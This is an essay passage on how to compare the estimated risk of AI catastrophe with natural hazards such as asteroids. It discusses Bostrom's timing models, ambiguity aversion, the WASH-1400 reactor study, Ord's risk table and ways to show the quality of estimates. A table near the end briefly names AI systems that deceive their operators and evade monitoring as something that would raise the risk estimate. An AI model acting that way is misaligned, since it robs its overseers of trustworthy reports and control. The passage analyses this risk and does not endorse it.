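*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists many ways a pause could do harm. Research might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. A pause that came too early might leave people unwilling to pause again when it would do more good, and the system for enforcing a pause might become oppressive. Bostrom thinks the safest version is for the leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. These possible harms don't show that delay would increase the risk on balance. Answering that question requires evidence about particular policies, which asteroid rates can't provide.

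### Aversion to unknown odds

Some people would say the gap in evidence should count directly, because a known risk is easier to accept than an unknown one of similar size. Economists call this attitude *ambiguity aversion*, and people show it when they bet on the red marbles in Ellsberg's urn. It differs from the risk aversion in Kent's argument, which applies even when everyone knows the odds.

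The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the attitude its best-known mathematical form in 1989. They proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions chooses as if she followed the worst-case rule on some set of probability functions. The most distinctive condition is that if she is indifferent between two uncertain bets, she likes a mixture of them at least as much as either, because the mixture may protect her against being wrong about the odds.

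The rule penalises whichever option has the less certain odds. People often take it to favour caution about new technology, but it does so only when the new technology's odds are the less certain ones.

Suppose that one path has a known 10% chance of catastrophe and another has a chance somewhere between 1% and 20%. A Bayesian whose weighted average over that range is 6% takes the uncertain path. An ambiguity-averse person compares the 10% with the worst case of 20% and takes the known path. With these numbers, ambiguity aversion counts against building advanced AI if that is the uncertain path, but in favour of it if the uncertain path is going without AI in a world of engineered diseases and nuclear weapons.

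Which path seems uncertain to an ambiguity-averse official depends on which hazards she counts. If she counts only asteroids and volcanoes, life without AI looks like the known option, with a risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century and probably no more than ten times that. Once she adds human-made hazards, that path becomes uncertain too. A natural-hazard standard leaves out these hazards, which are the hardest to estimate, so it tends to make ambiguity aversion count against AI. This is a weakness of the standard, and the official should consider the whole risk on each path before deciding which one she fears more.

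### Bostrom's comparison with ordinary deaths

Bostrom's 2026 paper uses a very different standard. He considers only the interests of people alive now, and the main harm of waiting in his models is that these people keep dying of disease and old age, at a rate of about 170,000 a day.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and they can expect about 1,400 years. Launching it increases life expectancy if the chance *x* that it kills everyone satisfies

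(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

so any risk below 97% is worth taking by this measure. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%. Bostrom doesn't treat this as a recommendation, and his later models allow for safety research, risk aversion and people's preference for benefits that come sooner.

He doesn't claim to know the risk either. He tries starting values from 1% to 99%, and *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* credits him for this and notes that his main disagreement with Yudkowsky is over how to frame the decision. One version of his model adds only safety research. If each year of research removes 10% of the remaining risk, the best time to launch under his formula is immediately for an initial risk of 5%, after about eight months for 20%, after nine years for 50%, and after nearly 16 years for 99%. So when ordinary deaths are the standard, the exact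 probability of AI catastrophe matters throughout the range that experts dispute.

With McAleese's figures, the choice of standard determines whether to launch or wait. If AI risk is 50%, a year's delay is justified in Bostrom's model only if it cuts that risk by at least about 1.2 percentage points. McAleese guessed 1 point, so the model favors launching immediately, whereas a comparison with natural extinction favors waiting. The results differ because Bostrom sets the same estimate of AI risk against a yearly death rate of 2.5%, which is 25,000 times Ord's yearly figure for natural existential risk.

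Bostrom's more detailed models divide the wait into the time before anyone can build superintelligence and a deliberate pause afterwards. He expects safety research to go fastest soon after such a system exists, when researchers can study it directly, and he often recommends pausing then for months or a few years. In one version, nobody knows the initial risk, so he gives equal weight to seven values that average 50%. Researchers then run safety tests, and a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it fails. This plan is more useful than a fixed launch date, although Bostrom admits that such tests could not reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

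The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence with risky surgery also faces a version of Kent's objection about third parties. A patient with heart disease can decide for herself whether to have an operation, but a company that launches a superintelligence takes the risk on behalf of everybody, including young and healthy people who would rather wait. Bostrom agrees that their interests differ from those of the old and the sick.

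The result also depends on leaving out future generations, which Bostrom reserves for later work. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. If extinction would also prevent the 10^17 future lives in Kent's rough estimate, saving all 62 million would justify an extra extinction risk of only about 1 in 1.6 billion. That is far less than the 1 in a million that a year's delay adds in natural extinction risk, so ordinary deaths would hardly affect the break-even risk, which would return to about 1 in a million.

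## Whether a side-by-side table misleads

Using natural risk as a standard for AI means putting the two figures side by side, and readers may then assume that both are equally well founded. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission ran into this problem with its *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400, which compared the risk of reactor accidents with those of hurricanes, air crashes and meteorites.

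### Reactors beside meteorites

Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed the study, which took 60 people three years. No American commercial reactor had yet released a significant amount of radioactivity in an accident, so his team had to estimate the risk, mainly with fault trees and similar diagrams. They worked out which combinations of failed pumps, stuck valves and human errors could melt a reactor's fuel, and put the chance of a melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. They then used weather records and census data to estimate how many people would die.

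The executive summary printed the results for 100 reactors, the number expected by about 1980, beside other hazards in the United States:

| Event | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Air crash | Once in 2 years | Once in 2,000 years |
| Hurricane | Once in 5 years | Once in 25 years |
| Earthquake | Once in 20 years | Once in 50 years |
| Meteorite impact | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 1,000,000 years |
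| Accident at one of 100 reactors | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 1,000,000 years |

The last two rows, for meteorites and reactors, are identical. Both sets of figures were calculated, because nobody had recorded a meteorite or a reactor killing 100 people, while the hurricane figures came from historical records. The rows don't show this difference.

The comparison began as public relations, according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* by Wellock (2021), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian. Earlier official work had estimated a worst case of perhaps 45,000 deaths, but without a convincing probability. James Ramey, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, the regulator's predecessor, wanted the public to see nuclear risk in the context of cars, lifts and aeroplanes.

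### What was wrong with the estimates

After complaints from Congress, the regulator asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that the study had "greatly understated" the uncertainty.

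The trouble came partly from a shortage of data and partly from *common-cause failures*, in which one event, such as a fire or an earthquake, disables several safeguards that engineers had treated as independent. For earthquakes, Rasmussen's team assumed that at least two safety systems would have to fail before the fuel melted. They calculated the chance of a double failure with an incorrect formula and forgot to allow for the number of different pairs that could fail. Ten systems, for example, make 45 pairs. The reviewers also found errors that made the risk look too high, such as not allowing for operators improvising, as they did during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

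The operating record was too short to correct these errors. American reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. A record that long has a 1 in 10 chance under the formula behind the survival bound, even if the true rate is 1 in 87 per reactor-year. Rasmussen's estimate was 230 times lower than that, and the difference depended entirely on his model. Frank von Hippel, one of the reviewers, doubted that the method could ever justify much confidence in a figure so far below the limit set by experience.

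### What was wrong with the presentation

The charts in the summary would have had other faults even if every estimate had been right. Reviewers of the draft had asked Rasmussen's team to correct how the hazard curves marked where recorded disasters ended and extrapolation began, but the team did not. The charts also had a narrower margin of error for the reactor probabilities than for the worst recorded disasters. According to the notes under them, a reactor figure could be five times too high or too low, while the figure for the largest known hurricane could be 20 times too high.

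The charts also counted only people who would die soon after an accident. A footnote explained this, but the axis was labelled "Fatalities", and the team ignored repeated requests to change it to "early fatalities". For an accident with a 1 in a million chance per reactor per year, the summary elsewhere gives about 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, which would mean 1,700 cases in ten years. With 100 reactors, the chance of such an accident in any year is 1 in 10,000. If most of the cancers were fatal, an accident that eventually killed 1,000 people was about a hundred times as likely as the table suggests. With these later deaths included, reactors would still have looked much safer than hurricanes, but less safe than meteorites.

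In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and stopped treating the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress the new policy with instructions for his staff. The instructions allowed staff to compare reactors with other hazards only if they showed how uncertain the reactor figures were and noted how hard it is to be confident in estimates far below what experience supports.

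### Why the method came back

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The accident began with a small loss of coolant, which the operators made worse. Rasmussen's team had identified both small leaks and human error as major contributors to the risk. The team had also been surprised by how likely a meltdown was. Experts had long assumed that the chance was about one in a million, Wellock recounts, but the draft study put it at 1 in 17,000, nearly 60 times higher.

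Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, an industry-sponsored reply to the Lewis review, agreed that the error ranges were much too narrow but argued that the study had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12. If that factor applies to melting, Three Mile Island is some evidence against the claim, though one accident cannot settle the matter. The accident came after about 300 reactor-years. Rasmussen's rate implied a 1.5% chance of a melt by then, and a rate 12 times lower implied about 0.1%.

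The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gradually brought probabilistic risk assessment back. Its policy statement, *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995), called for using it more widely wherever methods and data allowed. Engineers mostly wanted it for finding a reactor's weak points, which doesn't require comparing the risk from reactors with the risk from meteorites.

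### What readers take from Ord's table

Ord described his uncertainty much more openly than the reactor summary did. But his caption gives every row the same margin of error, a factor of three either way, although far more evidence supports some rows than others. A reader who takes the caption literally will think that Ord knows the risk from AI as precisely as the risk from asteroids.

The total of 1 in 6 is more misleading than any single row. The rows based on geological and astronomical evidence make the list look scientific, but removing every natural hazard would lower the total by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Nearly all of the total comes from judgements about AI, engineered diseases and other human-made dangers. The total is also the number people repeat. In *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, a data scientist notes that the Australian politician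 Andrew Leigh had recently used it in a speech.

Caveats get lost even when an author builds them into the estimate. Rowe and Beard (2018) write in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* that policymakers and journalists tend to turn a range into one number by taking its middle or one of its ends. Readers can also take a wide range to mean that nobody knows anything about the danger, and so ignore it. One published estimate puts the yearly chance of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.001% to 7%. A risk that could be as high as 7% a year deserves a great deal of attention.

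The usual reply is that words would hide even more. For example, the reactor study assured critics that if radioactive groundwater reached a fairly small river, the strontium would be "well below" the permitted concentration. Lewis and colleagues divided the study's own figure for the leak by its figure for the river's flow and got ten times the permitted concentration. They could catch the mistake only because the study included the figures as well as the reassurance.

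Lewis and colleagues didn't object to subjective probabilities. They pointed out that racetrack odds are subjective and match the results remarkably well over many races. But they wanted authors to show which numbers were judgements. Nobody can check an estimate of AI catastrophe against a long record of outcomes, so labelling it as a judgement matters even more.

Some experimental evidence suggests that numbers make decision-makers more careful. For a 2017 paper, Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser gave national security professionals descriptions of risky operations, with the chances stated either in words or in numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to approve the operations and more interested in gathering more information. However, when people made the estimates themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially if they were poor forecasters.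 This suggests that false precision is a greater danger to the person who fills in a table than to the person who reads it, at least when the reader is a professional with a decision to make.

### Is a ranking safer?

*Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* proposes reading Ord's table as a ranking. Its author separates *calibration*, whether the probabilities are right, from *discrimination*, whether they put the hazards in the right order. He argues that we have no way to check calibration, but that the order might still be useful. Rowe and Beard also think that policymakers can sometimes set priorities knowing only which of two catastrophes is more probable.

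An error that affects every row equally doesn't change the ranking. If all of Ord's estimates were ten times too high, their order would be the same. Lewis and colleagues trusted the reactor study's comparisons between accidents more than its absolute probabilities for much the same reason, since one team had used one method on all of them. But the commission told its staff to make such comparisons only where the accidents were similar enough that gaps in the data would not distort the results. Asteroids and AI are too different to meet that condition. For example, a poor analogy with other species might have led Ord to exaggerate the risk from AI, but it would not have affected his asteroid estimate.

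How safe the order is depends on the size of these separate errors and on the gap between the rows. Suppose that the errors in any two of Ord's estimates are independent, and that they follow a bell curve when measured in powers of ten. (The calculation uses odds, so that no risk can exceed 100%.) For someone with no other information, the chance that the true order is the reverse of Ord's is:

| Ord's order | Typical error: factor of 3 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 30 |
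| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI above engineered pandemics | 23% | 36% | 40% |
| AI above nuclear war | 0.1% | 7% | 16% |
| AI above all natural hazards | Under 0.001% | 2% | 7% |

Ranking AI above natural hazards is fairly safe even if both estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 30, but ranking it above engineered pandemics is little better than a coin toss. A printed ranking would make both comparisons look equally certain because it leaves out the size of the gaps between the estimates.

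Those gaps also matter for budgets, because knowing that AI ranks first isn't enough to choose between programmes. In the earlier example, one programme would halve the risk from asteroids and another would cut the risk from AI by 1%. If the two catastrophes are equally bad, the AI programme is the better choice only if an AI catastrophe is more than 50 times as likely.

A ranking doesn't avoid disagreement either. The data scientist who suggests it would rank AI much lower than Ord does, and worries more about climate change and nuclear weapons. To explain where he disagrees, he has to say something about how likely each catastrophe is, which requires the numbers that the ranking leaves out.

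### Adding a second scale

The alternative is to keep the numbers and show their quality separately, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. Its likelihood terms stand for probability ranges, with "very unlikely" meaning 0 to 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" meaning 0 to 1%. Its confidence terms run from "very low" to "very high" and depend on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree.

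This works less well for existential risks. "Exceptionally unlikely" would cover both Ord's 1 in 1,000,000 for asteroids and the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by AI, although the second is 3,800 times as high. The panel's guidance also reserves likelihood terms mainly for high-confidence findings. Under that rule, the AI row would have no likelihood, much like the "deeply uncertain" entry in RAND's table.

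A single confidence rating also combines things that a decision-maker needs to consider separately. Friedman and Zeckhauser proposed in 2018 to rate separately how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions range, and how much the estimate is likely to change with new information. The 2% chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth rested on reliable measurements, and astronomers largely agreed about it, but they expected it to change within months, so it made sense to wait for more information. Waiting makes much less sense for a forecast of nuclear war over the next decade, which rests on weaker evidence and may hardly change in that time.

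By 1990, the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz had designed a more detailed notation called NUSAP, after its five parts: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The first three are the estimate, what it measures and its margin of error. The assessment is an overall judgement of reliability. The *pedigree* records how the number was produced, with scores from 0 to 4 for such things as the underlying theory, the data and the agreement among colleagues. For data, experimental results score 4, field observations 3, calculated values 2, educated guesses 1 and uneducated guesses 0.

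Pedigree is most useful when an analyst scores each factor in an estimate separately. The frequency of asteroid impacts would get a 3 for data, because it is estimated from telescope observations and craters. The chance that humanity would never recover from an impact would get a 1, or perhaps a 2 from someone who trusts climate models of darkened skies. Both factors in Ord's AI estimate would get a 1. A single score for each row would hide that the asteroid estimate also contains a guess.

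### Do readers use it?

A second scale is useful only if people pay attention to it. Friedman and Zeckhauser tested theirs on national security professionals and found that each of the three kinds of confidence affected how they judged a proposed operation. In another experiment, inexperienced forecasters could tell the three apart when making their own political predictions. These results are encouraging, although the participants were answering a survey and read only a few short scenarios.

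In 2021, Claudia Schneider and colleagues showed about 2,100 Americans a graphic on how well eye protection prevents Covid infection. Some versions rated the quality of the evidence as high, some as low, and some gave no rating. People who saw a low rating trusted the information less and thought eye protection was less effective. People who saw no rating responded much like those who saw a high one. The differences were small, but the results suggest that readers of tables like Ord's assume the evidence is good unless told otherwise.

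Words alone convey probabilities poorly. In a 24-country study led by David Budescu and published in 2014, members of the public read sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's reports and took the likelihood terms to mean probabilities much closer to 50% than the panel intended. They did better when the numerical range appeared beside the words. None of these experiments used risks of one in a million, where people's answers already vary enormously with the format of the question. It is therefore plausible but untested that a table of existential risks would benefit from a column rating the quality of each estimate.

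### How Britain lists AI

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, avoids some of these difficulties by leaving AI out of its main comparison. It covers 95 *acute* risks, meaning sudden events such as floods, terrorist attacks and severe space weather, and plots the ones it publishes by likelihood and impact. A pandemic, for example, has a 5 to 25% likelihood and a "catastrophic" impact. According to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the common scales let people compare different threats accurately.

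The likelihoods are only roughly comparable because they cover five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for malicious acts, which change faster. A flood and a cyber attack that both have a 5% likelihood therefore appear at the same height, although the flood has a chance of about 1% a year and the attack about 2.5%.

The UK government classes AI as a *chronic* risk, a continuing problem that does its damage over many years, and assesses it by a different method. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis* discusses AI alongside climate change, biodiversity loss and organised crime. Officials also consider how AI might worsen acute risks, such as by making cyber attacks faster and easier. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister replied that these were in a separate AI risk register at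 the science department (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

Keeping AI separate makes sense for emergency planners, who need to know how many hospital beds or water tankers to prepare. But a sudden loss of control over AI doesn't fit the definition of a chronic risk very well. Anyone deciding how to divide money between AI and natural hazards also has to combine the documents themselves.

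Officials could add AI to the existing chart by drawing it as a bar instead of a point. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% or 1%, depending on the pace of progress. The bar would span the chart's two lowest bands, which cover risks below 0.2% and from 0.2 to 1%.

The chart would be much less useful for extinction by natural hazards. Ord's asteroid estimate is about 1 in 20 million over five years, 40,000 times lower than the top of the lowest band. The impact scale has a similar limit because its highest category already includes a national power cut.

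### An asteroid entry and an AI entry

Even for asteroids, published estimates differ more than a single table row can show. Rowe and Beard quote a chance of 1 in 10 million per year for an impact large enough to cause extinction, or about 1 in 100,000 per century. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* cites Jean-Marc Salotti, who in 2022 put the chance for the next century at about 1 in 300 million. Ord's 1 in 1,000,000 lies between these two estimates, which differ by a factor of 3,000, probably in part because researchers disagree about how large an asteroid would have to be to cause extinction.

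The entries below include Ord's estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, along with information missing from his table. They show the two factors behind each estimate separately because the evidence for them differs.

| | Asteroids and comets | Unaligned AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Range | 1 in 300 million to 1 in 54,000 | 1 in 1.1 million to 37% |
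| Meaning of the range | From Salotti's estimate to the highest estimate here of the chance that any asteroid over 1 km hits | Middle 90% of forecasts above zero in the 2022 tournament, for extinction by 2100 |
| Chance that the hazard arrives | 1 in 130,000 to 1 in 54,000, from telescope surveys and craters | 50%, from judgement in 2020 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe if it does | About 1 in 8, from judgement and models of the climate and harvests | 20%, from judgement and a comparison with other species |
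| What would raise the estimate | Discovery of a large asteroid on course to hit | Faster progress, or capable systems that deceive their operators and evade monitoring |
| What would lower it | Finding the remaining large asteroids, or food supplies that could outlast years of darkness | A way to verify a system's goals that keeps working as systems improve |

The top of the asteroid range is the limit set by measured impact rates, at least for asteroids over 1 kilometre, while the AI range only shows how much forecasters disagreed. The AI range also covers only extinction, so a range for existential catastrophe would probably be somewhat higher.

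A reader can use the separate factors to work out how much new evidence should change each estimate. If astronomers raised the share of large asteroids they have found from 95% to 99%, and none of the new ones was on course to hit Earth, the chance of an impact would fall from 1 in 130,000 to 1 in 650,000. If the 1 in 8 stayed the same, the risk of existential catastrophe would be about 1 in 5 million. For AI, someone who becomes certain that superhuman systems will arrive this century should double Ord's estimate to 20%, unless the same evidence also changes her view of whether people could control them. If she then concluded from safety research that the chance of losing control was only 2%, her estimate would fall to 2%.

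Even a one-line summary needs to say how each estimate was made, because most people will never see the full entries. A journalist could write "1 in 10, one philosopher's judgement" for AI and "1 in 1,000,000, from measured impact rates and a guess about survival" for asteroids.
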